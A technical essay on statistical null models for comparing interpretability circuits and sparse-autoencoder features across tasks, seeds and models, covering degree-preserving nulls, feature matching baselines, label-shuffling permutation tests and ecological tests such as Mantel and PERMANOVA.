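A degree-preserving null accounts for circuits favouring the same layers or busy components. It uses a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each component, with a one wherever a circuit contains a component. The null keeps every row total, which is the size of a circuit, and every column total, which is the number of circuits that contain a component. To generate such tables, the Curveball algorithm repeatedly picks two circuits, leaves their shared components in place, and randomly redistributes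 the components that only one of them has, so that both circuits keep their sizes. After many of these trades between different pairs, the table is random apart from its totals.

Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, measured how much the column totals matter in three tables from outside AI. One table lists which of 4,873 gene families occur in each of 66 organisms. Some gene families occur in far more organisms than others, much as some heads occur in far more circuits. After correction for the number of tests, 882 of the 2,145 pairs of organisms were significantly similar under the Curveball null. The same pairs and 1,185 more were significant under the hypergeometric test.

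Their approximation for sparse tables shows where the difference comes from. If two rows have n and m entries and there are N columns, the expected overlap is roughly

(nm/N) × (1 + variance of the column totals / squared mean of the column totals)

The first factor is the uniform expectation. The second is 1 if every component appears in the same number of circuits, and it grows as a few components appear in many more circuits than the rest. For the gene table, the second factor is about 1.87, but that table is too dense for the formula to be accurate.

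The hypergeometric test is sometimes stricter than Curveball. In a table of ingredients and recipes, where the column totals hardly vary, it found 293 of the 373 pairs that Curveball found, and no others. Catalano and Mantegna use Curveball as a benchmark because it holds the most information fixed, but they do not treat its results as the truth.

### Keeping random circuits connected

A search that builds a circuit backwards from the output, like that of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, can return only connected circuits. In GPT-2 small, it must start with one of the 157 edges that lead directly into the output. Two circuits found this way are therefore more likely to share edges near the output than two sets of edges drawn uniformly at random.

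A simple way to build a connected null is to start at the output and repeatedly add a random edge that leads into a component already in the subgraph, until the subgraph is as large as the real circuit. Shuffling the scores among the edges and running the original search on them gives a closer match, because the random circuits then obey every rule that the real ones did. Shuffling the scores only among edges between the same two layers would also preserve any preference for particular layers.

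### When a null is too strict

Each property that a null holds fixed is a kind of similarity that the test can no longer detect.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What it can no longer detect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-stratified | Number of components per layer | Similarity that consists of using the same layers |
| Type-matched | Number of heads and of MLP blocks | A shared reliance on MLP blocks |
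| Norm-matched | Number of components in each size bin | A shared reliance on components with large outputs |
| Degree-preserving | Circuit sizes and how many circuits contain each component | Overlap common to the whole collection |
| Connected | Circuit size and a path to the output | Overlap that any connected circuit would have |

A transformer has only one MLP block in each layer, so a null that matches on both layer and type keeps every MLP block where it is, and only the heads can provide evidence of similarity. If the null matches on norm bins that contain a single head each, the heads also stay where they are and can't provide evidence either.

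Curveball doesn't work when there are only two circuits. Their overlap is the number of components with a column total of two, which Curveball keeps fixed, so every random table has the observed overlap and the p-value is always 1. With more circuits, the average overlap over all pairs is still fixed, because it depends only on the column totals. Curveball can therefore show that some circuits resemble each other more than the rest do, but not that the collection as a whole overlaps more than expected.

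What the null holds fixed should depend on the claim. If the claim is that two tasks use the same specific heads, the null should hold the layer counts fixed, since using the same layers is a weaker and less interesting explanation. If the claim is that both tasks rely on a late stage of processing, the layers are the effect of interest, and a layer-stratified null would remove it. In general, it makes sense to hold fixed whatever the model or the search would impose on any task and let whatever the two tasks are claimed to share vary.

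### Unrelated tasks as a baseline

No list of properties can guarantee that a null accounts for everything that makes a component easy to select. A control task avoids the need for a list. The researcher runs the same discovery procedure on a task that should not involve the proposed mechanism, and counts how many components the resulting circuit shares with the circuit for the task of interest.

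Pandey did this by replacing the lying prompts in Gemma-2-2B. A factual question-answering task that still required a judgment of correctness shared 13 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy, as many as lying did. When he removed that judgment, the overlap fell to five heads. This is good evidence that judging correctness accounts for much of the original overlap. Sharing five heads out of 15 in a pool of 208 still has a p-value of 0.0019 under the uniform null, so rejecting that null can mean little. Sentiment and topic tasks gave similar overlaps, four to seven times the uniform expectation.

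The control weakens Pandey's evidence in Gemma-2-2B that instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to assert something false, uses the same heads as the other two tasks. Instructed lying shared six of its top 15 heads with sycophancy. The uniform null gives this overlap a p-value of 0.0002, but it is only one head more than the control without a correctness judgment. The share of the possible excess, introduced in the previous section, falls from 0.35 to 0.10 when the control's five shared heads replace the uniform expectation of 1.08. For factual lying, it falls only from 0.86 to 0.80. The evidence is much stronger in Qwen3-8B, where instructed lying shared 25 of 34 heads with sycophancy.

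Controls are even more useful for features, because their pools are so large. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey took the top 100 of 65,536 features for each task. Sycophancy and lying shared 41 features, 269 times the number expected if features were picked uniformly at random. Sycophancy and the classification of film reviews as positive or negative shared 24, or 157 times the expected number. Pandey compared the two overlaps with McNemar's test, which here takes the sycophancy features that appear in only one of the other two lists and tests whether they are split evenly between those lists (p = 0.002). Sycophancy therefore resembles lying more than it resembles sentiment classification, but its overlap with sentiment is still more than half as large. Pandey thinks the shared features serve the evaluation of statements in general.

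A control must use the same method, number of prompts and cutoff as the main comparison. *K-MSHC* (2025), a study of Gemma-9B, found an overlap of about 20% between grammar and arithmetic when it included weaker heads that its search selected at least half the time. Among the strongest heads, different tasks hardly overlapped. A baseline computed at one of these cutoffs would be wrong for the other.

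A single control task gives a reference value but no p-value. With 19 unrelated tasks, a researcher could compare sycophancy's overlap with lying to its overlap with each of them. If the overlap with lying were the largest of the 20, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, assuming that lying would be just another task under the null hypothesis. Very different controls make any related pair look special, while very similar ones may use the mechanism in question. A graded set, such as Pandey's controls with and without the correctness judgment, is more informative than either extreme. Even a study with a strict null needs unrelated tasks as a baseline, because their overlaps also reflect preferences for layers or components that nobody thought to hold fixed.

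### A null for the shape of a graph

All the nulls so far concern which components belong to a circuit. Two circuits can also resemble each other in how their components connect, even if they share none. Motif analysis, a technique from systems biology, measures this by counting small patterns of connection, such as the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B.

The null for these counts randomly rewires a graph's edges while keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. The z-score is how many standard deviations the real count is above or below the average of the rewired graphs. A motif analysis of 99 attribution graphs, covering prompts such as arithmetic, code and factual recall, used 1,000 rewirings per graph. Every graph had more feedforward loops than its rewired versions, with a mean z-score of 25.7. The profiles of different prompt types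 were nearly the same, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998.

The z-scores may overstate how unusual the real graphs are, because the random graphs may not have followed the order of the layers. Influence in an attribution graph runs only from earlier to later layers, so two nodes cannot influence each other and three cannot form a cycle. The analysis describes its random graphs as obeying this rule, yet it reports that two-way connections and cycles were much rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones, which would be impossible if the random graphs contained none. In a graph without cycles, any three interconnected nodes form a feedforward loop. Random graphs that allow cycles and two-way connections would therefore tend to have fewer of these loops, so part of the excess in the real graphs may reflect the order of the layers.

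Graph size also affected the scores. Before normalization, the z-score for feedforward loops had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges; after normalization, it was −0.02. Even after normalization, similar profiles are weak evidence that two prompts use a similar mechanism. In a permutation test that shuffled the prompt-type labels, no pair of types was more similar than randomly formed groups of graphs.

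## How can feature sets from different models or dictionaries be compared?

The baselines so far require an element to have the same label in both circuits. The fifth head of layer 9 is the same head in every circuit taken from GPT-2 small, so counting shared heads makes sense. Feature numbers don't match across dictionaries in this way. If a researcher trains two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations, feature 512 may respond to percent signs in one and to legal citations in the other.

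Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering an SAE's features changes neither its function nor the features it contains. But if a dictionary of 16,384 features were randomly reordered, a circuit of 100 features would share an average of only 0.6 feature numbers with the same circuit in the original. Set overlap is therefore undefined until the researcher decides which features correspond.

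### Finding a counterpart for each feature

An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. If two dictionaries are trained on activations from the same place in the same model, their decoder directions lie in the same space, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity.

Two models have separate activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between their features is not meaningful. The usual alternative is to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations token by token. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only models that split text into the same tokens, because otherwise the activations would not correspond to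 the same tokens.

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its most similar candidate, even if another feature has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each candidate once and maximises the total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose two features in one dictionary have these cosines with two in the other:

| | Feature p | Feature q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature a | 0.90 | 0.80 |
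| Feature b | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Suppose features a and b in one dictionary have similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 to feature p in another dictionary, and 0.80 and 0.30 to feature q. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a and b with p. One-to-one matching that maximises total similarity pairs a with q and b with p, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.30. Nearest-neighbour matching also makes the overlap between circuits depend on the direction of the search. A circuit containing a and b shares two features with a circuit containing p if the search starts from a and b, but only one if it starts from p.

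The choice of method seems to matter little for dictionaries of the same size and type. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. The choice probably matters more when one dictionary is much larger and splits a feature of the smaller one into several.

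One-to-one matching of equal-sized dictionaries gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so studies also need a similarity threshold. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions give it the same partner, and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

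Gerasimov and colleagues require only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The gap between 42% and 75% reflects both the looser criterion and differences in the models and SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for the same SAEs, which makes comparison with other studies easier.

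### How much similarity matching creates

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text search, calculates a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions and uses three standard deviations, 0.108, as its threshold for significance. That threshold is reasonable for a pair chosen in advance, but a random direction compared with 16,384 others would have a cosine above 0.108 with about 22 of them.

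Matching keeps only the best candidate, so the chance baseline is the largest of M random cosines, which is approximately √(2 ln M / d) in d dimensions. For 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions, this is √(19.4/768), or 0.16. That is slightly high, and the average best cosine is closer to 0.14. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) develops the general theory of such extreme angles.

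| Candidates | Approximation | Average best cosine, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 131,072 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Larger dictionaries therefore look more similar by chance, as do larger circuits if only their own features are matched. Even so, the highest cosine among all 268 million pairs from two random dictionaries of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions would be only about 0.21. Random directions in that space essentially never reach a cosine of 0.7, so chance inflates the share of features above 0.7 much less than it inflates the average best cosine.

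But real features are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If both dictionaries used only a 50-dimensional subspace, the average best cosine among 16,384 random candidates would rise to about 0.53.

Shuffling the pairs after matching does not correct for the fact that matching selects similar features. For example, when two random dictionaries of 16,384 features are matched by cosine, the average matched cosine is 0.14. After the partners are shuffled, the average is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 across shuffles. The matched pairs would therefore appear to be about 500 standard deviations above chance, even though the dictionaries are unrelated. A valid test repeatedly generates a new null dictionary, matches it using the same rule and threshold, and recomputes the score.

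### Null models for matched features

| Null | What it keeps | What a higher observed score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Number of features and dimensions | Selection of the best candidate as the only cause |
| Random directions with matched covariance | Also the directions in which activations vary most | A shared preference for those directions |
| Randomly rotated activations | All the information in the layer | Similarity that any set of axes would show |
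| Shuffled pairings | Both dictionaries | Similarity that does not depend on which features are paired |
| Dictionary from a randomly initialised model | Text, architecture and training method | Similarity that comes from the text or the method |

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) draw random directions with matched covariance by estimating the covariance from 100,000 tokens, sampling vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scaling them to unit length. They also found that SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A plausible explanation for both features in a pair is therefore weak evidence that the match is real.

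*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies the rotation null to neurons. It takes each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracts its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer. Picking the best match inflates both correlations, so the subtraction largely cancels this effect. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 Medium model had an excess correlation above 0.5.

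None of the random-direction nulls accounts for dictionaries that start from the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features across adjacent layers. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs perform almost normally even when each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Two features that start at the same point and move to that limit in unrelated directions would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.64 with each other. Comparisons should therefore use dictionaries trained from different seeds.

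Randomly initialised models are a useful null because an SAE can learn features from the text itself, such as one that responds to a single word. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs often had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether the underlying model was random or trained. Two models that read the same text could therefore have many matching features without having learned similar computations.

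### Comparing features across models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention heads. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features at every layer of both models and recorded feature activations on a million tokens. They then matched each Pythia feature with the most correlated of the 589,824 features across Mamba's 24 layers. The correlation between matched features averaged 0.681.

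For the null, they repeated the search with random SAEs that had the same number of features and the same sparsity. They estimate that the null average exceeds 0.196 less than 1% of the time. They ran only 16 repetitions, so this estimate assumes a normal distribution, but the observed average is so far above 0.196 that the assumption hardly matters.

A formula that assumes normally distributed activations would have been a poor substitute for this simulation, because sparse features can have much higher correlations by chance. With a million tokens and independent, normally distributed activations, the highest of 589,824 correlations would be only about 0.005. If every feature instead fired on just two random tokens with equal strength, a given feature would share one token with about two of the candidates, with a correlation of 0.5 in each case. It is therefore best to leave very rare features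 out of correlation matching.

To estimate how high the score could reasonably go, Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, which gave 0.725, and matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia, which gave 0.806. The Mamba result is about nine tenths of the way from the null to the 0.725 for two Pythia models. This is strong evidence that the features respond to the same text, but comparing with random SAEs doesn't reveal how much of the agreement comes from simple properties of the text.

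Lan and colleagues then tested whether matched features also have similar geometry. They paired features by activation correlation and compared the decoder directions with SVCCA, which scores how well linear maps can align two sets of paired vectors. The score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs.

Shuffling is more appropriate here than in the random-dictionary example because activations determine the pairs and decoder directions determine the score. However, the result applies only to the pairs Lan and colleagues kept, typically about 20%, after removing features for punctuation and similar tokens and requiring partners to share a keyword among their most activating tokens.

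The null distribution also depends on the number of pairs. In one comparison of Pythia models, 228 time-related pairs scored 0.59 against a shuffled average of 0.05, while 24 emotion-related pairs scored 0.83 against 0.15. In a comparison of Gemma models, 21 country-related pairs scored 0.39 against 0.17, with a p-value of 0.07. A single threshold for all concepts would have missed these differences.

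Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs from the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a version with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This makes it less likely that the text alone explains their main results. Comparing two random models with each other would be a harder test, because text-driven features would dominate both dictionaries.

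### Carrying ablations across SAE seeds

Two features can have the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained from a different seed. The study used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differed in model, layer or dictionary size. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched them one to one with features in each of the other four by decoder cosine, which gave 2,560 pairs.

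For each pair, Li subtracted one feature's contribution from the model's activations, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in output. He did the same for its match and calculated

output error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so a match that changed the output in the same direction but half as strongly would just pass.

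Li first checked the method on altered copies of the SAEs. For the rescaled copies, Li reordered the features, divided each decoder direction by a positive number, and multiplied the matching encoder direction and bias by the same number. This leaves every feature's contribution unchanged. The matching recovered the original order, and all 640 pairs passed. For the shuffled copies, Li kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder directions and biases. Every pair still had a decoder cosine of 1, yet none of the 640 passed, so decoder cosine alone can't show that two features do the same thing.

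| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Random-decoder pairs that passed, of 3,200 | Permuted pairs that passed, of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 0 | 0 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 0 | 0 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 0 | 0 |

The random-decoder control is more informative than the permuted control because Li searched for the best match again in each random SAE. The permuted control gives each feature another feature's match, so it shows only that arbitrary pairs fail. In two of the settings, Li also trained SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of the 5,120 pairs from these SAEs passed, so shared covariance does not explain the results either.

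At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed the output test. Comparing the two features' contributions at the layer where they are removed takes less compute than running the remaining layers. The error between the contributions is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations, and r is the ratio of their activation sizes. If the features never fire together, ρ is 0 and the error is at least 1, even when c is 1. Applying the same limit of 0.25 to this error mispredicted the output result for 23 to 34 pairs per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. Li added this comparison after seeing the main results, but the finding also held on new images and on a second sample of features.

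### From matched features to matched circuits

To compare two feature circuits, it is best to match the full dictionaries before looking at which features the circuits contain. The researcher can then translate one circuit's features into the other dictionary's labels and count the features the circuits share. If the permutation test shuffles only circuit membership, the same matching applies to every shuffle. But if the researcher matches only the features inside the two circuits, the matching must be redone after each shuffle, because the shuffle changes which features are available to match.

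Incomplete matching also limits the possible overlap. If 42% of features have a counterpart, two circuits of 100 features will typically share at most about 42, for a Jaccard index of 0.27, even if they carry out the same computation. The overlap between two circuits extracted for the same task from one model, using SAEs trained with different seeds, would give a realistic upper reference.

A low index may also mean that two feature sets divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappeared across seeds still spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Comparing the subspaces spanned by two circuits could therefore detect similarity even when their individual features don't match.

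Training one dictionary on both models removes the need to match features. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues do this for pairs of vision models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, using transcoders that span both models and several layers. The two models' circuits for a class typically shared a few hundred features, and these alone were enough for 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. However, joint training may encourage shared features. Training the same kind of dictionary on one trained model and one randomly initialised model would show how much sharing the method produces on its own.

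Researchers can also compare circuits by the roles of their parts. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba has an induction circuit much like the one in transformers, except that it tends to store a token's information at the next position. Counting matched features could miss this similarity in how the circuits work.

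## Do circuits from the same category resemble each other more than chance allows?

The null models so far generate random circuits, so each depends on an assumption about what makes a component easy to select. A researcher with several circuits per category can avoid that assumption with a label-shuffling test, which keeps the circuits fixed and reassigns only their category labels. As noted in the first section, components common to every circuit can't by themselves produce a large gap between within-category and between-category similarity.

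### The test, step by step

1. Extract one circuit for each prompt, or for each independent run on a fresh set of prompts, with the same discovery method and cutoff throughout.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of circuits and store the values in a matrix.
3. Subtract the mean similarity of different-category pairs from the mean similarity of same-category pairs. This is the observed within-between gap.
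4. Shuffle the category labels among the circuits, keeping the number of circuits in each category. The similarities stay the same, but some pairs change from "same category" to "different category" or back.
5. Recompute the gap.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 m times, and let b be the number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.
7. Report p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

A study that pools all its prompts into one circuit per category can't use this test, because it has no same-category pairs to average.

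The within-layer shuffle used the same formula. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the real gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 gaps, so it comes first with probability 1/(m + 1), the p-value the formula gives when b is 0. Dividing b by m would instead give a p-value of zero. With 19 shuffles, that would happen about once in 20 tests of a true null hypothesis, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing.

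Ties count towards b, so the code needs a small tolerance when it compares gaps. A shuffle that reproduces the real grouping can give a gap that differs from the real one in the sixteenth decimal place.

### Four circuits against four

Suppose a researcher has four circuits from addition prompts and four from subtraction prompts. The eight circuits make 28 pairs, 12 from the same category and 16 from different categories. Every same-category pair has a Jaccard index of 0.30 and every different-category pair has one of 0.20, so the gap is 0.10.

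There are 70 ways to choose which four circuits get the label "addition". Swapping the two labels doesn't change the grouping, so there are 35 distinct partitions, which is few enough to list them all.

| Circuits exchanged between the categories | Partitions | Mean within | Mean between | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the real labels) | 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| One from each | 16 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
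| Two from each | 18 | 0.233 | 0.250 | −0.017 |

Only the real partition reaches a gap of 0.10, so p = 1/35, or 0.029. The 35 partitions include the real one, so there is no need to add 1 to the count. Random shuffling gives nearly the same answer. About 286 of 9,999 shuffles would reproduce the real partition, and adding 1 gives p = 287/10,000, or 0.0287. With four circuits in each of two categories, the exact p-value cannot be lower than 1/35, however large the gap.

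### Why shuffling the pairs goes wrong

The 28 similarities come from only eight circuits, so they are not 28 independent observations. Shuffling the labels "same" and "different" among the pairs wrongly treats them as if they were. There are 30,421,755 ways to place 12 "same" labels on 28 pairs, and only one puts them all on the pairs with an index of 0.30, so this shuffle gives a p-value of about 1 in 30 million. An exact Mann–Whitney test on the two lists of similarities gives the same p-value, and a t-test on them also wrongly assumes independence.

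Almost all of those 30 million arrangements are impossible. If circuits 1 and 2 belong to the same category, and so do circuits 2 and 3, then circuits 1 and 3 must as well. Only 35 of the arrangements divide the eight circuits into two groups of four. The similarities also depend on one another, because each circuit contributes to seven of them, so computing every pair doesn't give the study more than eight circuits' worth of evidence.

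The error produces false positives when circuits cluster for a reason unrelated to the categories. Suppose a model has two interchangeable heads. Discovery keeps one head in eight circuits and the other in another eight, and each head comes with different neighbours. Two circuits with the same head have an index of 0.30, and two with different heads have an index of 0.20. If a researcher randomly assigns two category labels to these 16 circuits, eight to each, the pair-shuffling test gives p < 0.05 for 13% of all possible assignments and p < 10⁻⁸ for about 1% of them. Shuffling whole circuits gives p < 0.05 for only 1% of the assignments, so it is stricter than necessary but keeps the false positive rate below 5%.

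### When the labels are not exchangeable

The label-shuffling test detects any systematic difference between the categories, including differences in how the researcher wrote the prompts. If all the addition prompts above used one sentence template and all the subtraction prompts used another, the templates alone could produce a p-value of 1/35.

Templates can have a large effect on circuits. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each prompt in a task called indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The prompts varied in the order of the two names and used 15 templates for the wording. Franco and colleagues clustered the circuits by the Jaccard distance (1 minus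 the index) between every pair. The GPT-2 small circuits split into two clusters according to which name came first, while the Pythia-160M circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

The task was the same throughout, so a careless researcher could easily mistake these clusters for categories. For example, a researcher might compare GPT-2 small's circuits for prompts about shops with its circuits for prompts about gardens. If most shop prompts named the recipient first and most garden prompts named the recipient second, the circuits would appear to group by location even if they actually grouped by name order.

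*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from different variants of the same task, such as prompts with simpler or more complex syntax. When each circuit contained the top 5% of edges, the mean Jaccard index between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. This is far above the 0.026 expected by chance for circuits of that size, but circuits from the same variant could still be more alike than circuits from different variants. Some of the difference between variants may also be noise that would appear if one repeated the discovery on new prompts of the same form.

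### Shuffling within blocks

A blocked permutation test controls for a known nuisance variable by shuffling category labels only among circuits that have the same value of that variable. To control for templates, the researcher shuffles the labels separately within each template, so every shuffled data set has as many addition prompts in each template as the real data.

Suppose the two clusters among the 16 circuits in the previous example correspond to two templates, and category has no effect. The first category has seven prompts in template 1 and one in template 2, and the second category has the reverse.

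- The gap is 0.053. An unrestricted shuffle does at least this well in 65 of the 6,435 distinct partitions, so p = 0.010.
- Shuffling within templates allows 8 × 8 = 64 arrangements. All of them have the same gap, because the similarities depend only on the template and each arrangement has the same mix of templates. The p-value is 1.

Blocking doesn't help when every category has its own template, because all the labels within a block are then the same and shuffling them only reproduces the real arrangement. The solution is to write prompts for every category in every template before extracting any circuits. With four prompts from each category in each of the two templates, the number of permitted arrangements rises from 64 to 4,900.

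Other nuisance variables should be handled the same way. Prompts with the same answer may share the features that promote that answer. Prompts of the same token length have the relevant words at the same positions, which matters if the circuit distinguishes between positions. Circuits extracted with the same random seed may share sampled tokens or the same arbitrary choices between redundant edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues have three draws of prompts for each of five conditions. If circuits from the same draw shared a seed, one would shuffle the five condition labels within each draw, which allows 14,400 distinct arrangements instead of the 1,401,400 allowed by unrestricted shuffling.

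Blocking on all of these properties at once soon leaves some blocks with only one circuit, and those blocks contribute nothing to the test. It is better to match the categories on most of the properties when writing the prompts, and to block on the one or two likely to matter most.

Shuffling within blocks controls only for the property that defines the blocks. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) illustrates this with representations instead of circuits. To test whether words of the same category have similar representations, the study shuffled category labels only among words of similar length. A related test measured whether two networks agree on which words are similar, and it shuffled words only among others of equal length. The observed agreement exceeded every shuffled value, even when one network was untrained. An untrained network has not learned any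 meanings, so agreement with it must come from a property of the inputs other than length.

Repeated measurements require a different restriction on shuffling. Suppose a researcher extracts circuits from four addition prompts and four subtraction prompts, using five random seeds for each prompt, for a total of 40 circuits. A prompt's five circuits all belong to the same category, so they must share a label after shuffling. Shuffling all 40 labels independently would repeat the pair-shuffling error in a milder form. The test has 35 distinct partitions, the same number as with one circuit per prompt, because the extra seeds make each prompt's similarities less noisy but don't add prompts.

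### Gaps that come from size or spread

Two categories can also differ in circuit size, which affects the Jaccard index even when the components are random. Suppose each circuit in one category contains 100 of a model's 1,000 components, each circuit in the other contains 300, and all the components are chosen at random. The chance formula from earlier gives an average index of about 0.05 between two small circuits, 0.18 between two large ones and 0.08 between a small and a large one. With equally many circuits in both categories, the average index is about 0.03 higher within categories than between them. Apart from sampling noise, a permutation test with four circuits per category would again give p = 1/35.

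This is a concern for any study that selects components by a threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, found that circuits for rare words were systematically larger than circuits for common ones. Taking the same number of components in every circuit removes the problem, but a study can instead subtract the expected index for each pair's sizes before computing the gap.

The gap can also hide large differences between categories, because it averages over all of them. Suppose the index is 0.40 between any two addition circuits, and 0.20 between any two subtraction circuits or between a subtraction circuit and an addition circuit. The gap is 0.10 and the p-value is 1/35, as in the first example. Yet a subtraction circuit resembles an addition circuit as much as it resembles another subtraction circuit, so only addition has anything like a distinct circuit. Reporting the mean similarity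 within each category separately would show this.

Unequal group sizes make the problem worse, because they can produce a significant gap between categories that differ only in how much their circuits vary. Suppose eight addition circuits have an index of 0.40 with one another, four subtraction circuits have an index of 0.20 with one another, and pairs from different categories have an index of 0.30. We would see roughly this pattern if both categories varied around the same typical circuit but subtraction varied more. With equal numbers of circuits, the gap would be zero. Here, 28 of the 34 same-category pairs are addition pairs, which raises the mean within categories to 0.365 and the gap to 0.065. The real labelling has the largest gap of all 495 possible labellings, so p = 0.002.

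### Mantel, ANOSIM and PERMANOVA

Ecologists have long faced the same problem when testing whether sites of one habitat type have similar species. Three of their tests apply directly to circuits, and all three shuffle whole objects.

The Mantel test correlates the entries of two matrices and shuffles the objects in one of them, so that each object's row and column move together. To test categories, one matrix holds the similarities between circuits, and the other has a 1 for each same-category pair and a 0 for each different-category pair. Shuffling doesn't change the number of same-category pairs or the overall spread of the similarities, so the correlation is proportional to the difference in mean similarity between same-category and different-category pairs. The Mantel test therefore gives the same p-value as a permutation test on that difference.

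The Mantel test is more useful when the second matrix has continuous values. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits clustered first by template and then by language, so the researchers measured the distance between two languages using only pairs of prompts with the same template. Across the six pairs of languages, circuit distance correlated at 0.83 with a measure of syntactic distance and at 0.88 with a measure of genetic distance (how distantly related the languages are).

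The six pairs are not independent, because they come from only four languages. Those languages can be shuffled in 24 ways, so a Mantel test could not give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.042. Treating the pairs as independent would give the larger correlation a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. They found similar correlations in Gemma-2 2B, which is some reassurance about the circuits, but those correlations involve the same languages.

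ANOSIM (analysis of similarities) replaces the distances with their ranks. Its statistic is

R = (mean rank between − mean rank within) / (M/2)

where M is the number of pairs and rank 1 is the smallest distance. In the four-against-four example, the mean ranks are 20.5 and 6.5 and M is 28, so R is 1, its maximum. R would also be 1 if the two indices were 0.201 and 0.200, because ranks discard the size of the difference. An R value is therefore a poor substitute for the gap as an effect size.

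PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) compares the variation between categories with the variation inside them. It needs only the distances:

- The total variation is the sum of all squared distances divided by the number of circuits, N.
- The variation within categories is the sum of squared distances inside each category, divided by the number of circuits in that category and then added up over the k categories.
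- The variation between categories is the difference between the two.

The statistic is F = (between / (k − 1)) / (within / (N − k)). In the example, the distances are 0.70 within categories and 0.80 between them, so the total sum of squares is 2.015, with 1.47 within categories and 0.545 between them. F is 2.2, and category accounts for 27% of the variation. The p-value is again 1/35. PERMANOVA's main advantage is that it can include several factors, such as template and category, in one analysis.

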